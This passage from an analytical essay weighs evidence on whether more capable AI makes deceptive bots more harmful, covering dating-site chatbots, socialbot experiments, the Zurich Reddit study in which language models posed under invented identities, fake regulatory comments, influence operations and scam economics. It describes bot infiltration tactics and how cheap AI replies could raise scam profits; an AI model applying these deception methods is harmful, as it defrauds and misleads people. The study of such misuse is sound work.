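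JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating sites, had used almost the same method. In 2014 the FTC sued it, in the agency's first case against an online dating service. The FTC (2014) alleged that new users began receiving romantic messages as soon as they set up a free profile, almost always from computer-generated "Virtual Cupids". Users couldn't reply without a membership costing $10 to $30 a month, which then renewed automatically. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small "v" inside a "C". JDI paid $616,165 in redress and admitted no wrongdoing (ABA Journal, *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*). The settlement required clear disclosure of virtual profiles, and Kushner later found a notice about "Fantasy Cupids" on one of JDI's homepages.

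### Why such simple bots were enough

A bot's message such as "how r u?" gave men little reason to trust the sender, but the Ashley Madison platform made it more credible. The site's welcome message promised each man thousands of women in his city, and the link beneath it led to search results that mixed fake profiles with real ones. Real women used the site, and several wrote to Newitz to say they had enjoyed it. Bots' messages arrived in the same inbox as theirs, with photographs of real women attached. An outside fraudster would have had to make a convincing account and keep it from being deleted, but the site's owner ran these bots.

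The men had also joined hoping to receive such messages. The chatbot developer Bruce Wilcox told Kushner that many people online want to talk about sex, and that with chatbots "they don't require a lot of convincing". The bots' failures also looked ordinary to men used to dating, since real people often flirt and then disappear.

The paywall did most to hide the program's limits. A guest could read "u busy?" but couldn't ask a question that would expose the sender until he had paid, and by then the bot had usually stopped answering. The illusion therefore had to last only until he paid. The judges in Jones and Bergen's tests had five minutes to question ELIZA, whereas many of these men had no chance to question the bot at all.

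Customers' need for secrecy protected the scheme. *The (very human) secret of Ashley Madison's fembot success* (Timberg, 2015) suggests that the men would soon have noticed how alike the messages were if they had compared notes with colleagues, but they didn't because they were seeking affairs. Complaining was also risky. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) cites a CNN Money report that the company told customers who disputed charges that it would mail records of their activity to their homes.

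A more capable program might still have earned the company more. It could have written the profiles, which took paid staff years and delayed launches abroad. It could also have kept customers talking. Every message cost them credits, and the company said that 70 per cent of its revenue came from repeat purchases. In 2015 an engineer mocked up a system that would credit real women with 5 per cent of the profit from a man's purchase if they engaged him soon after he bought credits. The company doesn't appear to have used it, but the plan suggests that someone there thought it could make money from conversations that the bots couldn't hold. Longer conversations would also have had a drawback, because a man who chatted for weeks would eventually expect to meet.

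### How many men believed the bots

Nobody knows how many men the bots deceived. The leak contained four of about 550 database tables, and none of them recorded men's replies. Payment is only a rough measure of deception. The FTC counted more than 1.4 million Americans who paid for something on the site between 2002 and 2015, equal to about 9 per cent of its American male profiles. Some of these people were answering real women, and others may have suspected a bot and paid out of curiosity. Some men who never paid presumably believed the messages but didn't think a reply was worth the money.

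Light also raises the possibility that some men knew about the bots and enjoyed them anyway. The company disclosed in its terms of service that it created profiles for users' entertainment and did not conspicuously mark them as fake, but the terms ran to more than 10,000 words. Probably few men learned of the bots that way.

The FTC alleged that users could not tell the bots' messages from those of real members, but at least some users became suspicious. One man in Orange County, California, complained to the state's attorney general after wondering why so many women who had never looked at his profile were asking whether he was online. It is also uncertain how long the other users continued to believe the messages were real. That belief could easily outlast the conversation, because a bot that stopped sending messages made no further mistakes that might expose it. Russell assumed that the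 women had lost interest, and he learned of another explanation from the leak only after he had left the site.

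## Experiments with simple bots on Facebook and Twitter

Ashley Madison's bots ran on their owner's site, so nobody was trying to remove them. Most bot operators have to open accounts on platforms that try to remove bots. Two research teams tested how well simple programs could do under those conditions, one on Facebook in 2011 and the other on Twitter about three years later. Both ran socialbots, which are programs that operate a social media account and pass as a person. Because the researchers controlled the bots, they could count the responses, which nobody could do from the Ashley Madison leak.

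### Friend requests on Facebook

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network*, describe 102 bots that ran from a single computer for eight weeks. The researchers set up the accounts by hand, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female ones, and software then ran them. The bots could not hold a conversation, and the only text they produced was status updates made of random quotations from a website.

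The bots first befriended one another, so that none of them looked friendless. They then sent requests to 5,053 randomly selected users, at 25 a day per bot to avoid setting off Facebook's tests for automated activity. Within six days 976 people, or 19.3 per cent, had accepted. Over the next six weeks the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of people who had already accepted, and 1,921, or 54.6 per cent, accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80 per cent.

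In all, the bots sent 8,570 requests, and 3,055 people (36 per cent) accepted. The two stages add up to only 2,897 acceptances. Boshmaf and colleagues don't explain the gap, but some people may have accepted after the six-day count ended.

Shared friends probably account for much of the jump from 19 to 55 per cent, but the researchers did not assign shared friends at random. In the first stage, users with many friends accepted requests more readily, and people who appear in others' friend lists tend to have many friends. In the second stage, the bots therefore approached a more sociable group, who might have accepted more often even without shared friends.

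Accepting a bot's friend request exposed personal information even though the bots asked for nothing else, because Facebook showed friends more than it showed strangers. A stranger could see the email addresses of 2.4 per cent of the people who accepted, while the bots could see those of 71.8 per cent. For birth dates the share rose from 3.5 to 72.4 per cent, and for phone numbers from 0.9 to 21.1 per cent.

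The bots also learned more about roughly 1.09 million people who had not accepted a request but were friends with someone who had. The share of these friends whose email addresses were visible rose only from 2.6 to 4.1 per cent, but that added about 16,000 addresses, compared with about 2,100 from the people who had accepted.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, and all 20 had female profiles. As far as the researchers could tell, it blocked them only because users had reported them as spam. In an earlier pilot, Facebook blocked 93 per cent of 15 accounts that neither befriended one another nor posted updates. The pilot was small and may have differed in other ways, but random quotations and a list of fake friends seem to have made most of the later bots look ordinary.

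### Followers on Twitter

Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network*, tested which traits make a socialbot successful. They ran 120 bots for 30 days in a factorial experiment, with five bots for each of the 24 combinations of four traits: the profile's gender (male or female), its activity level (high or low), which of two methods it used to write tweets, and which of three groups of 200 users it was assigned to follow. The researchers could then compare all the highly active bots with all the less active ones, because the other traits were evenly spread between them.

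Volunteers chose profile photographs that looked like those of typical students. The bots were inactive at night. During the day, the more active half ran at random intervals of up to one hour, and the rest at random intervals of up to two hours. Each time a bot ran, it posted or retweeted something and followed one to five of its target users.

Over the month the bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 accounts, an average of 38 per bot. Summaries of the study sometimes differ because a 2014 preprint, *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, gave the total as 4,999. Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots. Most of these were among the last 30 the researchers created, probably because Twitter had become suspicious of so many new accounts from the same internet addresses.

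The table gives the share of the variation in the surviving bots' follower numbers that each trait explained. Combinations of traits explained the rest.

| Target group | Activity | Way of writing tweets | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 61.9% | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| Users who tweeted about web programming | 72.6% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Software developers connected to one another | 49.3% | 2.0% | 20.5% |

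Activity mattered most in every group, but a more active bot both posted more and followed people faster, so the experiment can't show which attracted followers. The choice of targets also had a large effect. Bots did best with the users who shared an interest in programming and worst with the developers who were already connected. This seems to conflict with the Facebook result, where connections helped, possibly because the Facebook bots entered a circle of friends through someone who had accepted them, while the Twitter bots approached the developers as outsiders.

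### Whether the quality of the text mattered

Half of the Twitter bots only copied other people's tweets and posted them as their own, choosing tweets that contained words popular with the bots' targets. The other half did this too, but also posted tweets from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in a sample of text.

Freitas and colleagues illustrate the method with three sentences: "I like turtles", "I like rabbits" and "I don't like snails". "Like" follows "I" two times out of three, and "don't" follows it once. A program that picks words by these odds might write a new sentence, "I don't like rabbits". The bots' version used three-word sequences and learned from their targets' recent tweets. It did not take meaning into account and often produced nonsense, such as "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all".

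The bots that posted some of this nonsense gained slightly more followers than the bots that only reposted, and many more retweets, replies and other interactions. Freitas and colleagues infer that Twitter users could not tell the generated tweets from human ones, possibly because many real tweets are informal and ungrammatical.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of text quality. The generator's vocabulary came from the targets, so its tweets may have been closer to their interests than reposts from strangers. The analysis also left out suspended bots, and Twitter was more likely to suspend those that used the generator, so the results may be missing some bots whose writing gave them away. The three bots with the highest scores on Klout, a commercial measure of online influence, had only reposted.

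Still, human-written tweets gave the bots no clear advantage in gaining followers. This somewhat supports the moderate claim, because a language model could hardly write single tweets that look more human than tweets by humans. But a model might have kept more accounts from suspension by writing better original text, and it could have replied to the people who wrote to the bots.

### Social signals in place of conversation

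The judges in Turing tests had little except the conversation to go on. Facebook and Twitter users could look at a profile, and the signals they found there required no language ability:

- **Shared friends.** A mutual friend works like a reference, even if that friend accepted the bot without a thought. Each acceptance also gives the bot a reference for the next request.
- **A photograph and a name.** On Facebook, people accepted 22.3 per cent of first-stage requests from female profiles and 15.9 per cent from male ones. Boshmaf and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment in which about 20 per cent of users accepted fake strangers, but over 60 per cent accepted copies of people who were already their friends.
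- **Signs of ordinary use.** Old posts, existing friends and regular activity make an account look as if somebody lives behind it. A timer and a supply of other people's words can provide them.

Neither team ran bots without photographs, so the experiments measured the effect of the gender shown, not the effect of having a picture. The evidence is strongest for the effect of shared friends, even allowing for the more sociable people in the second stage.

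Where these signals work well, a better program can add little. If 80 per cent of users already accept a bot's request, a perfect imitation of a person could raise acceptances by at most a quarter. Only 19 per cent of strangers accepted, which left more room for improvement, but better writing can make little difference when users decide after a glance at a profile.

Boshmaf and colleagues found socialbots on sale for up to $29 each, so an operator could have bought a network the size of theirs for about $3,000. Keeping the accounts open was harder than buying them. Both platforms have had more than a decade to improve their defences, so success rates may be quite different now.

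### What a click shows

Accepting a friend request takes one click and seems harmless. Many who accepted presumably assumed the account belonged to a person, but some may have accepted every request without thinking. In the harm formula, the acceptance rate belongs under "share who respond", and it is weak evidence of how many of those people would believe a false story or send money. However, the click alone was enough to expose their Facebook data.

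A follow on Twitter is even weaker evidence. The bots had only 600 target users, so at least 1,352 of the 1,952 accounts that followed them were not targets. Some of these may also have been bots, since Freitas and colleagues noticed unknown accounts, presumably automated, that followed their bots in the first days and then unfollowed them. About three-fifths of the interactions were retweets or "favourites", which also take a single click. Freitas and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that it was still unclear whether socialbots could influence people's decisions about products, brands or political candidates.

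A recent experiment on Reddit found that reaching users does not necessarily change their behaviour. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users small awards with a one-line message, from either an openly labelled bot or an account that looked human. The study covered 2,442 cases, including a comparison group that received nothing. Recipients were more likely to thank the apparent human than the bot, so they had noticed the difference, but neither account's awards made them post more over the next 12 hours. Bot awards presented as the result of a lottery seemed to make people post less, though this may be due to chance because the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons.

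### Language-model accounts on Reddit

The closest recent field experiment with language models measured changes of mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used them to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that their authors or moderators had not since deleted. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these success rates:

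| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 17% |
| Models that also had guesses about the author's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| A model trained on the forum's past winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

For each post, the software wrote 16 drafts and picked the best, and a researcher reviewed every comment, whereas the human figure is an average over everyone who tried. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 per cent. That is well below the rates for the two best conditions, though the total may include follow-up comments that the analysis left out.

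The accounts were deceptive. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 43 per cent, the model claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and in 65 per cent it appealed to first-hand experience. The researchers report that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments. But users can award a delta for a sound argument as well as for a false life story, so the success rates don't measure how much the lies contributed to persuasion.

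The experiment included no crude bot for comparison, so it didn't measure how much the models' capability added. A bot that posted random quotations would presumably have earned no deltas, since changing someone's mind on the forum usually takes an argument about that person's post. Capability therefore probably matters much more for this task than for collecting friends or followers.

Platforms can block even bots that use a capable model. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly labelled AI account that posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they contained links or a disclosure that they came from a bot. Some later comments stayed up and got likes and replies. The Facebook bots had avoided most of this trouble by doing very little that looked unusual.

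## Fake public comments and Russian troll accounts

A fake submission to a public consultation adds to the total as soon as it arrives, whereas the bots on Facebook and Twitter had no effect until a person clicked. In 2017 a handful of marketing companies and one student sent a US regulator more than 16 million fake comments.

### The net neutrality consultation

The regulator was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was considering whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. More than 22 million comments arrived, a record. The New York Attorney General's office investigated them and concluded in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Press coverage of the findings gives three sources:

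| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | For keeping the rules |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | For keeping the rules |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million and ran through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members include AT&T and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021). It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to attract supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead. They used real people's names without consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The whole budget works out to about 50 cents per fake comment.

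The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. If the companies didn't know, the lead generators also deceived their own clients, who had paid for real supporters. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

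The student is the clearer example of how little the task required. Using automated software and fake names, one person came within a million comments of matching a $4.2 million campaign. Neither he nor the companies had to hold a conversation. Officials have no easy way to question a comment's author, as a judge could question ELIZA after an odd reply, and nobody could do so for 22 million comments.

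It is less clear whom the comments deceived. The investigators concluded that many of them gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal, which suggests they were aimed at the press and the public as well as the commissioners. Fake comments for keeping the rules outnumbered those against by 9.3 million to 8.5 million, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. The student's comments therefore had no visible effect on the outcome, and the FCC might have repealed the rules even without the industry's comments.

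US law partly explains this. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both handled public comments as federal officials, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more weight on the substance of the distinct arguments. They add that a high total still attracts press coverage and serves as a rough gauge of public opinion. The number of comments may therefore matter mostly outside the agency.

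Until September 2026, commenters could inflate that total without writing extra comments. The form on regulations.gov, the federal government's comment website, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. The site added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, so a language model would not have helped. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one consultation, where the displayed total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, when the true number was just over 164,000.

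Better software might still have helped the fraudsters of 2017 avoid detection. Schneier on Security (2021) argues that investigators caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can produce genuine-looking comments at scale. Detection mattered less than this suggests, because the findings came more than three years after the repeal. Genuine-looking comments are a more serious problem for an agency that does read for substance. A model could write thousands of distinct submissions, each with invented details about what a rule would cost a small business, and officials would have to take these more seriously than copies of a form letter.

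A fake comment can be fluent and still carry a dead person's name, which anyone can check against death records. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on workplace retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

### The Internet Research Agency

Around the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, used people to run social media accounts that posed as Americans. The 2018 US indictment of the agency describes hundreds of employees, some of whom worked day and night shifts to suit American time zones. They could follow the news, make jokes and answer replies, which no program of the time could do well, so if their posts achieved little, clumsy software can't have been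 the reason.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tried to find out what the Twitter accounts achieved. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected every post from the accounts these people followed over the eight months before the election, 1.2 billion in all. They used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the Russian posts that could have appeared in each person's feed.

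An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but most of them could have seen very few. The top 1 per cent of respondents, 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Exposure to ordinary political content was also uneven, but much less so. The top 1 per cent accounted for 24 per cent of exposure to news organisations and 37 per cent of exposure to politicians.

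The Russian posts also had a lot of competition. Each day in the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four of them, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans presumably favoured Donald Trump already.

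Eady and colleagues compared each person's survey answers before the campaign with their answers at the end of it. The survey covered eight policy issues, political ideology and how far apart people thought the two candidates were. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in any of these, or between exposure and voting.

### How much the null result rules out

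A study can fail to find an effect because it was too small, so Eady and colleagues also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, but not a smaller one. If answers on a 100-point scale typically differ by 30 points, a fifth of a standard deviation is six points.

The study's central estimate is that exposure to these tweets lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a decrease of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. The top of that interval is about as large as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But it applies only to Twitter users, who were roughly a fifth of American adults, and Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that the tweets decided the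 election by changing the minds of the people who saw them.

Eady and colleagues can't rule out that the tweets had some effect. Exposure wasn't random, and people who saw many of the posts differed from those who saw none in ways that could have hidden an effect. A small group of committed partisans had most of the exposure, so the estimates depend heavily on them. The same posts might have worked differently on undecided voters if they had seen them. The study also leaves out the hacking of politicians' emails and other platforms, including Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

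The survey measured opinions and votes but not whether people believed the accounts were American, so it does not show how many were deceived. Many probably were. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure came from retweets, mostly by ordinary users, few of whom would knowingly have passed on posts from a Russian agency. The accounts may have deceived nearly everyone who noticed them about who was writing and still have changed hardly any votes. In that case, a more convincing disguise would have added little.

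### The argument over supply

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes a similar, more general argument. It argues that falsehoods were already cheap to produce and that the internet already held far more of them than people read. Demand limits consumption, and it comes mainly from a small group of people with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions. If a model doubles the number of false articles, those readers don't gain more time to read them.

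They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the higher-quality misinformation. Journalists can use the same tools, and because reliable content is so much more common, misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable news to offset the difference. They also argue that a model can personalise a message but doesn't lower the cost of getting it in front of someone. In the harm formula, better text therefore doesn't increase the number of people reached.

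In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined all 78 cases of AI use in WIRED's database on the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a synthetic copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that somebody could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. The best-known example, a robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, was a fixed recording that a voice actor could have made.

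The cost estimate is persuasive for a single video or recording, but not for large numbers of them. At $300 each, a thousand different recordings for a thousand small audiences would cost $300,000 without AI and very little with it. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, so we can't use it to tell whether such campaigns matter. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have gaps, and they exclude financial scams from their argument because a more sophisticated video might well convince more victims.

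Simon and colleagues left a larger gap when they set aside, in a footnote, chatbots that pose as people, build relationships with users and only then feed them false information. They called this possibility "entirely speculative". By early 2025 the University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit were arguing with individual users under invented identities, though in single threads, not long relationships. A message from an apparent acquaintance doesn't compete for attention the way another article does, so the argument about saturated demand applies less well to it.

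### Whether swarms are different

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) bases its argument on that kind of interaction. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses in real time. A swarm works across platforms and needs little human supervision. Unlike a traditional botnet, which repeats a message on a schedule, it could join a community, learn its slang, test many versions of a claim and spread the one that works best.

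They accept that technical shortcomings don't fully explain Eady and colleagues' result, and note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think the result illustrates the limits of human staff, who are expensive, slow and able to try only a few variations. A swarm would remove those limits, and would work mainly by creating a false consensus. People take cues from what others around them seem to think, so a few dozen apparently independent neighbours who agree may sway someone who wouldn't be persuaded by one stranger with a good argument.

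This is a substantive reply to the argument about supply, because it concerns who appears to be speaking and how many of them there are. But it assumes that swarm accounts can win an audience, which Simon and colleagues would dispute. Real communities also have limited attention, and platforms remove accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied text and posting times to defeat detectors that look for copying. That is plausible, but an operator would still have to create or acquire thousands of accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content.

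Schroeder and colleagues also describe the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copies the same articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. They conclude that its main readers are programs that collect text for training language models. If so, the network resembles the net neutrality comments, because its operator hopes that repetition will influence a system that takes in text in bulk. Crude copying may be enough for that, and better writing would add little unless developers filter out the duplicates.

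### Recent campaigns that used AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign allows a useful comparison because its operators used ChatGPT for two jobs. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They also used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles.

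The model was available for both jobs, so the difference probably comes mainly from the channel. An editor who accepts an article gives it readers and some credibility, which a new account lacks. The model may still have mattered to the articles, because polished English gives Persian speakers a better chance with an English-language editor. It is unclear how many people read the articles, let alone believed them.

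The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the campaign's false stories spread widely enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the operators impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

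A forged letter that an official has to deny has more effect than thousands of ignored comments, but people forged documents long before AI, and a good forgery takes only one competent forger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. Yet OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on its scale of how far campaigns spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

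Campaigns that relied more on AI-made posts have mostly done badly. A China-linked campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but most of its posts drew little or no engagement, so OpenAI put it in the lowest category. Another campaign, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025, and none of its posts there had more than four retweets. Its videos with an AI newsreader had about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

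These cases come from a company that can study only the campaigns it catches, and the ones it misses may be better. The company also has a commercial interest in its models not looking dangerous. But other researchers describe a similar pattern. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) find in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, that AI has mainly increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

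The evidence so far supports Simon and colleagues on mass-produced posts. It is much less informative about swarms, because none of these campaigns clearly was one. People directed the Russian and Iranian operations, and batches of comments don't adapt to the replies they get. The best evidence that somebody is trying to build something closer to a swarm comes from leaked documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seems to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents can show what a company plans or sells, but only data from the platforms could establish whether its accounts win real followers, which Newstop Africa's main account largely failed to do.

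## Advance-fee emails and the economics of an implausible script

In an advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises the victim a share of a large sum, asks for a smaller payment to release it, and then either invents more fees or disappears. The best-known version is an email from a supposed Nigerian prince, official or lawyer who needs help moving millions of dollars abroad. Sending it costs almost nothing, but somebody has to correspond with each person who answers. Unlike an influence campaign, which benefits from every extra reader, the scam can therefore lose money if too many people reply.

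### Letters from Spanish prisoners

Swindlers ran the same fraud by post long before email. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) uses police and Foreign Office files to trace it in Britain to the early nineteenth century. In 1905 a "Luis Ramos" wrote to Paul Webb, a London shopkeeper, from a military prison in Barcelona. He said he was dying, had £37,000 in an English bank, and needed someone to rescue his daughter and the luggage that held the bank receipt. More letters followed, some from a supposed prison chaplain in different handwriting, and then a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice of Ramos's death. The request for money, £59, came only in the last letter. Webb went to the police, but Margaret McAllister in Scotland sent the same "chaplain" a cheque for £60.

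Each target took weeks of skilled work, and the writer still made mistakes. He addressed one of his letters to Webb to another man, and he wrote to a firm's founder who had been dead for over twenty years. By the 1930s "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City was using a typewriter to send dozens of letters to people he found in *Who's Who*. He put less work into each one and only occasionally added supporting documents. With email, the first message later took even less work to send, but answering replies remained much closer to the effort it had been before.

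### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the absurd story in these emails helps scammers by putting off people who would waste their time. On one website that catalogued scam emails, 51 per cent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. By then Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed in "Nigeria", so naming the country made the emails easy to recognise as scams. Herley doubts that the scammers were stupid, because the rest of the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation.

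His model sorts recipients into viable targets, who would eventually pay, and non-viable ones, who would not. A non-viable person may well believe the story for a while. If she asks questions for a fortnight and then talks to her bank, the scammer has deceived her but has only lost labour by it. The model uses six quantities:

- **N** is the number of people who receive the email.
- **d** is the viable density, the share of them who would pay if the scammer pursued them.
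- **G** is the net gain from each viable person who replies.
- **C** is the cost of corresponding with a non-viable person who replies.
- **t** is the true-positive rate, the share of viable people who reply.
- **f** is the false-positive rate, the share of non-viable people who reply.

The scammer's profit is then

profit = N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

The first term is the income from victims, and the second is the labour spent on everyone else. If every recipient replied, t and f would both be 1, and the scam would be profitable only if d were greater than C/(G + C).

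The scammer can't set t and f separately, because a more believable story draws more replies from both groups. Suppose he lines up possible emails from the most absurd to the most believable and moves along the line in small steps. A step that raises t by Δt and f by Δf changes his profit by

N[d·G·Δt − (1 − d)·C·Δf]

The step is worth taking as long as this is positive, or in other words as long as

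Δt/Δf > ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

Under the model's assumptions, the early steps bring in relatively many viable people and the later ones mostly sceptics, so the ratio on the left falls as the scammer continues. He should stop where the two sides are equal, because each additional victim there comes with G/C people who will never pay, and the cost of answering them cancels the gain.

When viable victims become rarer, a scammer has to be choosier, even if his costs and gains stay the same. Herley illustrates this with a scammer who, given one viable and one non-viable person, could pick out the viable one 90 per cent of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a victim as he loses on a non-viable person. If one person in ten is viable, his most profitable strategy catches 8.18 per cent of the population. If one in a hundred is viable, it catches 0.34 per cent. A tenfold drop in viable people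 therefore cuts the number he catches 24-fold. Herley assumed bell-shaped curves, which affect these figures but not the direction of the effect.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer emails 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are viable targets. Each viable person who replies is worth $2,000, and each non-viable person who replies costs $20 in labour. A plausible email draws replies from 60 per cent of the viable people and 1 per cent of the others. An absurd one draws replies from 30 per cent and 0.05 per cent, respectively.

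| Email | Cost per non-viable reply | Victims | Others who reply | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | $20 | 60 | about 10,000 | −$80,000 |
| Absurd | $20 | 30 | about 500 | $50,000 |
| Plausible | $0.20 | 60 | about 10,000 | $118,000 |
| Absurd | $0.20 | 30 | about 500 | $59,900 |

The plausible email finds twice as many victims as the absurd one, but it loses money if each time-waster costs the scammer $20. Switching to it would add about 317 time-wasters for each extra victim, and the money from that victim would cover only 100. If software cuts the cost to 20 cents, the same money covers 10,000, and the plausible email becomes the better choice. With these numbers, it is more profitable than the absurd one once the cost per time-waster falls below about $6.30.

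On this account, the scammer used a crude script because labour was expensive. The script is therefore poor evidence for the moderate claim that more capability adds little harm. He could always have sent a better email, but he couldn't afford to answer all the people it would attract. With a cheap model that can hold the conversation, he can switch to the better email, which doubles the number of victims. If he kept the absurd email, cheap replies would earn him another $9,900 but add no victims.

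The example depends heavily on the assumption that absurdity puts off sceptics far more than it puts off victims. The absurd email halves replies from viable targets but cuts replies from everyone else twentyfold. If it cut both twentyfold, the scammer would find three victims and lose about $4,000.

### Whether scammers choose absurdity

Herley has no data on either rate. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* describes this as perhaps the weakest point of his argument, because he counts which countries the emails mention, not which emails lead to payment. Beginners may be sending out huge numbers of Nigerian stories that almost always fail, while a few better-written emails earn most of the money. The crude email would then be "the weapon of the weak scammer", who lacks the means for anything better and hopes to get lucky once.

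The article also offers more ordinary reasons for naming Nigeria. The first successful scammers were presumably Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied them, which would also explain why so many other emails name neighbouring countries. Some victims ask for documents or fly out to meet the officials, and a Nigerian posing as a Romanian would struggle to arrange either. Naming Nigeria may also make the story more believable, because people abroad have heard of its oil wealth and corruption.

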